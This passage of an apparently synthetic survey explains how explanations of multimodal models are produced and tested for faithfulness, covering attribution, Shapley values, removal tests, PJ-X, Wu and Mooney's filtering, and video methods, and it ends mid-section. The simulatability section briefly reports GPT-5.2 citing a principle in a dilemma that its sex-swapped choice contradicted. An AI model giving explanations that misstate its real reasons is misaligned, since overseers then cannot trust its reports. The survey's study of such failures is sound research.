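# Justifying a model's output from its input across images, video and sound, and testing whether the justification is faithful

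## What a justification of a model's output claims

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning that studies why a trained model gives a particular output. For models that take in images, video or sound, an explanation usually identifies part of the input as the reason for the output, using a sentence, a heat map laid over the picture, or both. For example, a model might receive a four-second video clip with sound and output the label "dog barking", with the reason "because a dog barks" below it.

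That short sentence implies three separate claims. The first is that the clip contains a bark, which anyone can check by playing it. The second is that the bark helped to produce the label. Playing the clip cannot confirm this, because the model might have relied on the sight of an open-mouthed dog. The third is that "bark" is the right name for what the model used. If the model responded to the half-second in which the dog barks, but would have responded in the same way to a slammed door, then the explanation identifies the right moment in the clip but misnames what the model detected there.

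### Kinds of explanation

*Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review by Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, adopts a definition of modality as "the way in which something happens or is experienced"; in practice the word means a kind of input, such as image, video, sound or text. An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Drawn over an image, the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map. A semantic justification gives the reason in meaningful terms, such as a bark or a red light, whereas an attribution gives only locations and scores. Either can be post-hoc, meaning it is made for an already trained model without changing how that model decides.

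Rodis and colleagues sort the published methods by counting the modalities on each side, the model's input and the explanation.

| Class | Model's input | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| UU | one modality | one, of a different kind | a bird photograph, explained by a sentence |
| UM | one modality | two or more | a bird photograph, explained by a heat map and a sentence |
| MU | two or more | one | a question about an image, explained by a heat map |
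| MM | two or more | two or more | a question about an image, explained by a heat map and a sentence |

The dog clip with its one-line reason is an example of MU. The review also sorts methods by mechanism (attention, gradients, counterfactual examples, graphs and others) and by the stage at which the explanation arises. Intrinsic methods derive the explanation from the model's own structure and parameters. Separate-module methods train a second model to explain the main one, either alongside it or afterwards. The review uses "post-hoc" only for methods that work from the model's output alone, though the term commonly also covers a second model trained afterwards. A method's class does not show whether its explanations describe the model accurately.

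### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard reference on that question is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a short opinion piece from natural language processing (NLP). In it, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying reasons, and assumes the model used them. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so a determined critic will always find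 some input on which the explanation and the model diverge. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

Text explanations are especially prone to this problem. A generator trained on reasons that people wrote learns to write what people would find reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this training does not guarantee faithful explanations.

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, distinguished introspection explanations, which describe how a model reached its output, from justification explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is an introspection explanation, while a justification would mention the bird's red eyes. The researchers chose to generate justifications because they thought non-experts would find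 them more useful. Their generator received a classifier's image features and predicted species for a bird photograph. Training rewarded it for reproducing sentences that people had written about the birds, and for writing sentences from which another network could recover the species. These rewards favoured sentences that fit the image and the class, but did not depend on what the classifier had relied on. The generator could therefore have cited the red eyes even if the classifier had recognised grebes by the water around them.

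A rationalisation is a justification generated from the input and output alone, without access to the model's internal state. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) contrasted rationalisation with explanation from internal state for a driving model. In the dog clip example, a second model that received the clip and the label and then wrote "because a dog barks" would be rationalising. The bark might be the reason for the first model's output, but the second model would have no way of finding out.

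### The dog clip in numbers

Suppose, still inventing, that the model gives a score between 0 and 1 for "dog barking", and that an engineer runs it four times.

| Input given to the model | Score for "dog barking" |
|---|---|
| neither sound nor video | 0.10 |
| sound only | 0.85 |
| video only | 0.30 |
| both | 0.90 |

The two inputs together raise the score by 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide such a total among the contributors. Each one's share is its marginal contribution, the change it makes when it joins, averaged over the sets of other contributors it could join. With two inputs there are only two such sets, the empty one and the one holding the other input. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, write out this two-input case for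 a medical model that combines tissue images with gene readings. With $v$ for the score, their formula gives

$$\phi_{\text{sound}} = \tfrac12[v(\text{sound}) - v(\text{neither})] + \tfrac12[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{video})]$$

$$= \tfrac12(0.85 - 0.10) + \tfrac12(0.90 - 0.30) = 0.675$$

$$\phi_{\text{video}} = \tfrac12(0.30 - 0.10) + \tfrac12(0.90 - 0.85) = 0.125$$

The shares sum to 0.80, as they must. Sound accounts for about 84% of the rise and video for about 16%.

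A different reason for the label, "because a dog is visible", is a poor account of this model, even though it is true of the clip and most people would accept it. The picture carries a small share of the total, and removing it lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.85. The soundtrack's share of 0.675 shows that the model used the sound, but not whether it used the bark, the traffic behind it or any loud noise. To justify citing the bark, someone would have to split the soundtrack into smaller parts, and then replace the bark with something equally loud that no one would call a bark.

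### Four ways to test an explanation

Each of the four main tests involves changing something and observing the effect. An intervention is a deliberate change to the input, the model's internal state or its written reasoning. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, used to find out what the model would have done.

The most direct test is to remove the feature that the explanation names. If the bark was the reason for the output, removing it should lower the score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the two usual measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after removing the named features, so a large value supports the explanation. Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else, so a small value supports it. For "the sound" as a reason in the dog clip, comprehensiveness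 is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. For "the picture", comprehensiveness is 0.05 and sufficiency is 0.60.

Scrambling a model's weights tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the heat maps each time. Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network and keeps only the positive signals, stayed the same however many layers were randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible long after the map's values had lost their relation to the original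 ones, so Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakens the verdict on particular methods by reporting that the outcome depends on the task and data, and that Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass on specially built tasks. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights, so a map that passes may still be incorrect.

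When a model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, called a chain of thought, a tester can edit the text and let the model continue. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use four edits: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing the opening, and replacing the whole text with meaningless filler. If the answer depends on the reasoning, every edit except the paraphrase should change it. They then trained three small language models, on text questions only, to do better on one edit test at a time. Improvement on one test carried over to another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second set, so a good result on one edit test is only weak evidence about the others.

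The remaining test asks whether the explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do on new inputs, a property known as simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave other language models a question and the tested model's answer, and had them predict its answer to a slightly different question, once without its explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

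$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors were right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of text questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

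*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes the same kind of test with human users as well as model judges, and treats simulatability mainly as a sign that an explanation is useful. An explanation can be useful in this sense without being faithful. In most footage, a barking dog is also visible, so "because a dog is visible" would help an observer predict the dog-clip model quite well even though the model relies mostly on sound. Only clips where sight and sound disagree, with a silent dog on screen or a bark from behind a fence, would expose the error. Whether the test catches such errors therefore depends heavily on who chooses the new inputs and how. Mayne and colleagues drew theirs from real datasets, changing at most two features at a time.

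A justification has input grounding if its stated reasons change when the evidence they name changes. For example, if someone removes the bark from a recording, the explanation should stop mentioning it. A justification has output dependence if the output changes when someone changes the content of the stated reasons. If someone rewrites "a dog barks" as "a door slams", the label should no longer be "dog barking".

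Output dependence makes sense only when the model produces its reasons before its output. In the dog clip as first described, the label comes before the sentence explaining it. Editing that sentence cannot change the label, so an unchanged label would show nothing about the explanation. Input grounding applies in either order, but it is a weaker assurance than it seems. A second model that rationalises the classifier's label can easily pass by mentioning the bark exactly when it is present, even though the classifier may have used the picture throughout.

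### Why checking is hard

People can supply the correct label for an input, but nobody has a record of the model's true reasons to check an explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. When people mark the parts of an input that ought to matter, they measure plausibility instead. Testing whether people work better with the explanation doesn't measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasons.

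Researchers can work around the missing record by building tasks whose answers they already know. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, calls for synthetic tasks in which each modality's contribution is known. Swift and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data before turning to patients. When the outcome depended wholly on the combination of two inputs, the measure attributed 99.7% of the effect to the combination, and when each input acted alone, it attributed less than 1%. This validates the measure, but synthetic data cannot show whether it stays accurate on a large model with messy inputs.

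Removing part of an input creates a problem, because something has to replace it. A photograph with a grey rectangle in it, or a soundtrack that drops to digital silence for half a second, is unlike anything in the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation. A fall in the score may mean that the model has lost its evidence, or only that it handles unfamiliar inputs badly. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) adds that the random weights with which training began can then influence the explanation, which readers would not expect. It proposes a change to training, but this does not help with a model already in use.

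In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that which attribution method looked most faithful depended on whether the filler was black, an average colour, noise or something else. They compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images, replacing the pixels that each method ranked highest and recording how fast the model's score fell. They proved that this dependence holds even in a linear model, where one group of methods is optimal when zeros replace the pixels and a different group is optimal when random noise disturbs them. None of the existing fillers they tested both removed the information and kept the image natural. With most fillers, the model still confidently predicted a class from an image made entirely of filler.

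Even a perfect filler would leave the outline of the region it covers. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) showed in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that the shape of the mask can reveal the class, so a dog-shaped hole may still count as evidence of a dog. All four scores in the dog example are open to these doubts, because each partial score depends on what the engineer substituted for the missing sound or video.

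The inputs also interact. Consider two more invented models that both score 0.10 with neither input and 0.90 with both. One scores 0.50 on sound alone and 0.50 on video alone. The other stays at 0.10 until it has the two together. Shapley values come out the same for both, 0.40 for sound and 0.40 for video, though one model adds up two independent clues and the other needs them in combination. An interaction term tells them apart:

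$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{sound}) - v(\text{video}) + v(\text{neither})$$

The term is 0 for the model that adds and 0.80 for the model that combines. (Swift and colleagues multiply it by one half.) For the original dog clip it is −0.15, which means the two inputs together raise the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. A negative value is hard to interpret because, as *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) notes, it does not by itself distinguish redundancy, where either input could stand in for the other, from antagonism, where one works against the other. In the dog clip, the value may be negative because the score cannot exceed 1, while the separate effects of 0.75 and 0.20 would raise it from 0.10 to 1.05.

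Redundancy can also make the removal measures rank reasons in opposite orders. Suppose the dog barks twice and the full clip scores 0.90. The first bark alone scores 0.80, and without it the second bark and the picture still score 0.88. As a reason, "the first bark" has excellent sufficiency (a fall of 0.10) but hardly any comprehensiveness (a fall of 0.02). "The picture" has poor sufficiency (a fall of 0.60) but higher comprehensiveness (a fall of 0.05). Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between each of them and a third. They argue that the choice of measure needs its own justification, based on the purpose of the explanation.

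Agarwal argues that because modalities interact, we should stop explaining them one at a time. He describes a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One method produces a heat map over the lungs and another highlights a word in the notes, so a clinician naturally concludes that the model weighed both, when it may have ignored the X-ray. In his other example, a sentiment model receives cheerful words in a sarcastic tone of voice. Together they signal displeasure, but an explanation of the words alone would suggest the opposite. He wants explanations defined over all the modalities jointly, with keep-and-remove tests for each modality.

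The sarcasm example supports him better than the X-ray example. Running the model once more with the X-ray blanked out would show that it ignores the X-ray, with no theory of interaction needed. The heat map misses this because it compares parts of the lung only with one another, not with the notes. Sarcasm is harder because the meaning of one input depends on the other. The cancer study by Swift and colleagues found little interaction of this kind in its models. It made up between 3% and 5% of the total in four different designs, including one that multiplies the two inputs together, although processing the inputs separately at an earlier stage may have reduced it. Separate explanations lose little for such models, but establishing this took a joint measurement, and the result depended on what replaced a missing input. One design showed 3.03% interaction when average values were used and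 12.13% when zeros were used.

Among joint methods, *MM-SHAP* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide a model's reliance between text and image, but *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) objects that such overall shares discard interactions between modalities. *MultiSHAP* (2025) scores every pairing of an image patch with a word for whether the two reinforce or suppress each other. Joint methods are not yet the norm. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed work published between 2020 and early 2024. They found that most of it relied on attention, the weights by which a network mixes information from different parts of its input, which often misses interactions between modalities, and that evaluation was largely unsystematic. One obstacle is the amount of computation required, since two inputs need four runs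 of the model and every further input doubles the number. Swift and colleagues had to give up on scoring individual patches of a tissue image because it would have taken more than 50,000 runs per patient.

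## Image question answering: a sentence and a heat map

In visual question answering, a model gives a short answer to a question about a photograph. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built an early system that gave a written reason and a heat map with each answer. When asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about a photograph of a hot dog, the system answered no, wrote "because it is a hot dog with a lot of toppings", and highlighted the hot dog. For another meal it answered yes, cited the variety of vegetables on the table, and highlighted the vegetables but not the bread.

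### Collecting human explanations

No suitable explanations existed to train such a system on, so Park and colleagues collected two datasets. VQA-X adds explanations to part of an existing set of questions about everyday photographs. Many questions in that set, such as the colour of a banana, leave little to explain, so the researchers chose ones that earlier annotators thought only someone aged nine or older could answer. They also added pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. VQA-X has 28,180 images, 32,886 question-answer pairs and 41,817 explanations averaging under nine words each.

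ACT-X covers activity recognition, where the model names what a person in a still image is doing. It has three explanations for each of 18,030 images, which come from YouTube videos and show 397 activities. Annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" in at least ten words and without naming the activity. For both datasets, other workers outlined the image regions that best justified the answer, producing 6,000 outlines per dataset.

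The annotators explained the correct answer without seeing a model's output or being asked how a model might have reached it. Their sentences record why a person would accept "mowing the lawn" as the right label for a picture.

### The pointing and justification model

The system, PJ-X, has an answering model and an explainer. The answering model divides the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, describes each cell with 2,048 numbers, and turns the question into another list of numbers. It multiplies the image and question features element by element and uses the result to compute an attention map, which consists of 196 weights, one per cell, that sum to 1. It then uses those weights to average the cells' features, combines the average with the question again, and picks one of 3,000 common answers.

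The explainer starts once the answer is fixed. It turns the answer into numbers and multiplies them into the image-question features from the answering model. This product gives a score $\bar\alpha_{n,m}$ for each cell, which the explainer converts into a second attention map:

$$\alpha_{n,m} = \frac{\exp(\bar\alpha_{n,m})}{\sum_{i,j}\exp(\bar\alpha_{i,j})}$$

This second map is the heat map that the user sees. The explainer uses it to average the image features $f^I$, and combines the average with the question features $f^Q$ and answer features $f^y$:

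$$f^X = \Big(W_1\sum_{n,m}\alpha_{n,m}f^I_{n,m}+b_1\Big)\odot\big(W_2f^Q+b_2\big)\odot f^y$$

Here $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned. A text generator then writes the sentence from $f^X$, one word at a time. The explainer learns where to point only from the annotators' sentences, not from the human outlines, by giving weight to the cells that help it predict the annotators' words.

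The heat map is therefore not the attention map that the answering model used. The explainer receives some of the answering model's internal features, so it is not a pure rationaliser, but its training does not reward it for reporting how the answering model used those features. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their system a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", like one person explaining what another person did.

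### What the evaluation measured

Park and colleagues first compared the generated sentences with human ones. On BLEU-4, which scores shared sequences of up to four words, PJ-X reached 19.5 out of 100 on VQA-X. A version without the explainer's attention map scored 18.0, and a version trained on ordinary image descriptions scored 5.9. For 1,000 correctly answered questions, they also asked three people to compare each generated sentence with a human one, without saying which was which. At least two of the three rated the generated sentence equal or better in 45.1% of cases, compared with 38.2% for ACT-X.

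Both results measure plausibility, and word overlap is a weak measure even of that. In *e-ViL*, a later comparison of explanation systems, Kayser and colleagues (2021) point out that two correct explanations can share hardly any words. For example, "she is smiling broadly" and "her team has scored" could both justify saying that a girl is happy. Across the explanations they tested on VQA-X, BLEU-4 correlated with human ratings at only 0.373.

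Park and colleagues judged the heat maps by how closely they matched the regions that people outlined. They used two measures: the earth mover's distance, which is how far the weight in one map would have to move to turn it into the other, and the correlation between the two maps' rankings of the cells.

| Map | Distance, VQA-X | Distance, ACT-X | Rank correlation, VQA-X | Rank correlation, ACT-X |
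|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single random point | 6.71 | 6.59 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| equal weight everywhere | 3.60 | 3.25 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| the answering model's own attention | 2.77 | 4.78 | 0.221 | 0.010 |
| the explainer's heat map | 2.64 | 2.54 | 0.342 | 0.393 |

Here too, resemblance to human highlights measures plausibility, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. Park and colleagues concluded that learning to write explanations improves pointing, and their figures support this if good pointing means pointing where people do. But the same figures make it harder to read the heat map as an account of the answering model. On ACT-X, the answering model's own attention was further from the human outlines than a map with equal weight everywhere, yet the map shown to users matched the outlines fairly well. The evaluation does not show that the heat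 map is faithful to the answering model. The mismatch does not prove it unfaithful either, because researchers dispute whether attention shows what a model relies on.

Park and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people spot errors. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether the system had been right. It had been right in half the cases. Explanations raised participants' accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0% on VQA-X, and from 51.5% to 80.5% on ACT-X. These large gains show that the explanations were useful, but they are little evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation can give away the hidden answer. For a photograph of a woman playing the cello, PJ-X predicted a guitar and wrote that she was "strumming a guitar". A participant who reads this next to the correct answer can tell that the system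 made a mistake without learning what caused it.

Park and colleagues present the guitar sentence as a sign that the explainer is consistent with the answering model, but the explainer received "guitar" as an input, so any competent rationaliser would have produced something similar. The example is also evidence against input grounding, because the sentence describes an instrument that fits the predicted label but not the picture.

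### The objection to human explanations

A human explanation in VQA-X depends on the image, the question and the correct answer, but not on the model. Suppose one model answers "surfing" because it detects a surfboard, and another gives that answer whenever it detects white foam. Training would reward both explainers for producing the same sentence, perhaps "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard", which describes how to solve the task. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2023), a master's thesis on explanations of this kind, quotes a definition by Camburu that explicitly distinguishes a sound argument for the right answer from an accurate description of how the model decided.

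An explainer may not need the image. Kayser and colleagues cite the surfboard sentence as an explanation that someone could guess from the answer alone, and find many like it in VQA-X. One system they compared gave its language model only the question, the answer and a list of detected objects. Human raters gave its VQA-X explanations 67.1 out of 100, against 65.4 for PJ-X.

However, an accurate model may often rely on the same evidence that people cite, in which case a human-style sentence will often be correct. Park and colleagues also defend justification as a goal in itself. They consider "why would one say this is an image of a calico cat" a basic question for AI, while conceding that the answer may not help an engineer debug a model. This defence is reasonable for a system that teaches people about cats, but it fails when someone needs to know whether the model used the evidence or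 only happened to agree with it. It fails most clearly for wrong answers, which have no human explanations in VQA-X. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a method should interpret incorrect predictions just as well as correct ones, so they reject human-provided labels in tests of faithfulness.

### Wu and Mooney's response

Wu and Mooney (2018) made a similar complaint about PJ-X in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*. To try to fix the problem, they still trained on human explanations, but only those that fit what the answering model had used.

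Their answering model divides the image into at most 80 objects and gives each an attention weight. They trained this model first and then froze it. The explainer uses the weighted object features, so it starts from what the answering model attended to.

To decide which sentences fit, Wu and Mooney used Grad-CAM, which estimates each object's contribution to a score from how quickly the score would change if the object's features changed slightly. They applied it once to the score for the predicted answer and once to the probability that the explainer gives to a human sentence $y$. Each application yields a list $g$ with one number per object, and the cosine similarity of the two lists is the faithfulness score:

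$$S_f(y)=\cos\big(g(\text{answer}),\,g(\log p(y))\big)$$

In an invented example, a surfing picture contains three objects: the surfer, the wave and the board. If the answer's list is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and a sentence about the surfer yields (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), the similarity is 0.99. A sentence about the wave that yields (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.24. Wu and Mooney set the threshold at 0.3, so the explainer would train on the first sentence and discard the second. They also discarded explanations when the answering model was wrong. About 15,000 of the 29,000 training explanations remained. For those, they added a penalty of $1-S_f$ to the training objective, which pushes the explainer to rely on the same objects as the answering model.

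About 30% of the human explanations failed the similarity test. Wu and Mooney suggest that either the person cited something the model had not used or the explainer did not connect the words to the right objects. The method cannot distinguish between these cases because the score depends on an explainer that is still being trained. Few explanations scored between 0.1 and 0.6, which the researchers interpret as a clear boundary between faithful and unfaithful ones. Training may have created part of that gap, since it raises the scores of explanations that pass and excludes the rest.

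| System and training data | Explanations | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Distance from human pointing | Gradient similarity | LIME match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 29,000 | 19.5 | 71.3 | 2.64 | – | – |
| Wu and Mooney, unfiltered | 29,000 | 24.4 | 88.8 | 2.41 | – | – |
| Wu and Mooney, random sample | 15,000 | 24.1 | 83.4 | 2.59 | 0.38 | 0.601 |
| Wu and Mooney, filtered | 15,000 | 24.7 | 85.1 | 2.56 | 0.45 | 0.651 |
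| Wu and Mooney, filtered and aligned | 15,000 | 25.1 | 86.7 | 2.52 | 0.56 | 0.705 |

CIDEr is another measure of overlap with human sentences. Most of the improvement over PJ-X came before any filtering, so it is mainly due to the new architecture. With equal amounts of data, filtering and alignment each helped a little. The unfiltered system with all the data still did better on CIDEr and on human pointing. These columns measure plausibility, as does a survey in which workers rated whether the highlighted regions supported the answer. About 70% of their ratings were positive.

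The last two columns are meant to measure faithfulness. Gradient similarity rose from 0.38 to 0.56, but the filter selects for it and the penalty directly increases it, so the rise mostly shows that the training worked as designed.

The LIME result is better evidence. LIME explains a single prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. Wu and Mooney made 256 altered versions of each example, hiding each object with a probability of 0.4, and found the objects that most affected the answer. They then checked how closely these resembled the objects linked to nouns in the explanation. The table gives the results for the two most influential objects. Because this test changes what the answering model receives, it doesn't simply repeat the training objective. But the score is lenient. It takes the best match for each influential object, so linking extra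 objects can never lower it, and a similar-looking object earns partial credit. Wu and Mooney report no score for objects picked at random, so it is hard to say how good 0.705 is.

### What the repair leaves open

Wu and Mooney answer part of the objection. If one model relies on the surfboard and another on the foam, their filter can keep different training sentences for each, which PJ-X could not do. Jacovi and Goldberg still list Wu and Mooney's paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness. That seems a little harsh, because Wu and Mooney report separate faithfulness tests, though they do treat closeness to human explanations as a further success of faithful training.

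A larger weakness is that the filter treats Grad-CAM's maps as the truth about the answering model. The maps can be wrong even though Grad-CAM passed the weight-scrambling test, because gradients can saturate. Once a score has levelled off, small changes to an object barely affect it, even if removing the object would change it a lot. Ambsdorf replaced Grad-CAM with a method less prone to this problem and tested the similarity measure on a newer system. He removed the explainer's direct access to inputs such as the question and the answer, expecting it to depend more on the answering model's features and to score higher. On VQA-X the expected rise did not appear for either the image or the question. Either the change did not make the explanations more faithful or the measure failed to detect the improvement, and there is no record of the model's true reasons to check against. *Enhancing Understanding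 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty for current language models.

Even a perfect gradient map would identify only objects. Suppose the system says that a man looks happy "because he has a smile on his face". The map may correctly highlight the man even if the model relied on his party hat. Testing whether the model relied on the smile would require changing his expression and nothing else. Neither 2018 paper ran such a test. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, later did so for newer models by editing what an explanation named, and found substantial gaps in faithfulness across 120 examples.

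The filter also drops an example from training if the model relied on foam but no annotator mentioned it, or if the model got the answer wrong. The explainer therefore never learns to mention foam. Given a similar picture later, the finished system still produces an explanation, but it has learned only human reasons. Its explanations are therefore least trustworthy where the model departs from human reasoning, which is where users most need them.

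There is little independent evidence on the filter. Kayser and colleagues rebuilt only Wu and Mooney's base model, which lacks the filter, partly because they found the other versions hard to reproduce from the paper. Raters gave the base model's VQA-X explanations 63.2, slightly below PJ-X at 65.4 and well below human explanations at 84.5. Both rebuilt systems used the same image features, so Wu and Mooney's original lead may have come partly from their more precise object outlines.

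Both systems are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still depends on human explanations. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) trained the explainer in *CAuSE* partly on VQA-X because they had no true explanations of their classifier's decisions. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (2025) also uses the dataset. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer models on human reasons from a similar dataset, A-OKVQA, after finding that models given those reasons answered the questions almost perfectly.

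## Video action recognition: frames, motion and altered videos

An action-recognition model receives a short video and names what someone in it is doing, such as swinging a baseball bat. The evidence for its answer may be a region of the picture (the bat), as it always is in a photograph. It may also be a moment (the frames in which the bat meets the ball) or a movement (the twist of the batter's torso), which no single frame contains.

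A heat map extends easily to video by scoring every part of every frame. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseball swing to show why the result is hard to interpret. If the map highlights the batter, the model may have used either the twist of his torso or his helmet and jersey, since the same bright patch covers both. The difference matters because a model that relies on the jersey will fail on someone swinging a bat in a garden. Such shortcuts are common. *SemanticMoments* (2026) attributes them to training on action labels, which a model can often predict from an object or scene alone.

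How much a model relies on frame order depends heavily on its training data. In *Interpreting video features*, Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020) played test clips backwards to two kinds of network. On a dataset with classes such as moving something from left to right, with arbitrary objects, the score of the better network, I3D, fell from 0.43 to 0.09 (1 would be perfect). On a dataset of six actions, including walking, boxing and clapping, it fell only from 0.86 to 0.80. In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) found that newer models that answer questions about videos in words also do substantially worse when the frames run backwards.

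### Removing parts of a video

One way to make a heat map for any video model is to remove parts of the video and record how the score changes. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*, broke this procedure into seven steps:

1. Divide the video into regions.
2. Decide which regions to remove in each run.
3. Decide how many runs to make.
4. Fill the removed regions with something else.
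5. Run the model.
6. Summarise the scores as one number per region.
7. Draw the result.

The regions can be blocks in a grid that spans space and time, or superpixels, which are clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A third option is to divide the first frame into regions and follow them through the video, but this fails when a person walks into view later. It also gives each region the same importance in every frame, so it cannot show when something happened.

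Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted six explanation methods to video and compared them with four that already worked on video. Four of the six came from work on images. The other two, LOCO and univariate predictors (UP), had not been used on visual data before, as far as they knew. They tested the methods on three networks (TimeSformer, TANet and TPN) and three datasets. Kinetics 400 and UCF101 contain videos from YouTube, and ETRI-Activity3D shows people doing everyday things at home. From each dataset they took 30 videos that all three networks had classified correctly, so the comparison did not test how well the methods explain errors.

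| Method | Regions | Removed in each run | Runs | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | superpixels | about half | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 21% | 30% |
| Video Kernel-SHAP | superpixels | varying numbers | 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 28% | 28% |
| Video RISE | grid | about half | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 3% | 36% |
| Video SOS | grid | one block | 1,183 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 35% | 40% |
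| Video LOCO | superpixels | one | about 200 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 70% | 36% |
| Video UP | superpixels | all but one | about 200 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 72% | 26% |

The scores are averages over the three networks. Deletion removes the map's highest-ranked regions a few at a time and averages the model's confidence across the steps, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a fully blurred video and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so higher is better. Average drop blurs regions more heavily the lower their importance on the map and measures the loss of confidence, so lower is better. Pointing is the share of videos in which the map's highest point falls inside a box drawn around the person.

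Video LIME did best on deletion and insertion, Video RISE on average drop, and Video SOS on pointing. The pointing test used 30 videos, so a single video changes a method's score by more than three percentage points. Pointing scores also measure plausibility, because the box marks where a person expects the evidence to be. In a clip of cricket bowling, several methods highlighted the wicket, which counted as a miss because it lies outside the box around the bowler, even though a model could reasonably use it to recognize the action.

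Most of the methods differ in several steps, which makes it hard to tell which design choice caused a result. Video LOCO and Video UP come closest to a controlled comparison. They use the same superpixels and number of runs, but LOCO removes one region at a time and UP removes all regions except one. UP did worse on every measure except the average drop, where both did badly. Gaya-Morey and colleagues think a video with nearly everything blurred is too unlike the training data for the model to recognise anything in it.

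They always filled the removed regions with a blurred copy of the video, because black patches disturbed the networks so much that they couldn't recognise the class whichever region was covered. Blur was probably the better choice, but the deletion, insertion and average-drop tests used it too. A high score therefore means that the map predicts how the model reacts to blur, which might differ from how it reacts to other kinds of removal.

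### Choosing what replaces the missing frames

Suppose a woman claps in a 16-frame clip and a model labels it "clapping" with a score of 0.95. To find out whether the eight middle frames matter, an engineer replaces them in three ways.

| Filler for the middle frames | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| black | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| a blurred copy of the same frames | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| the last frame before the gap, repeated | 0.35 | 0.60 |

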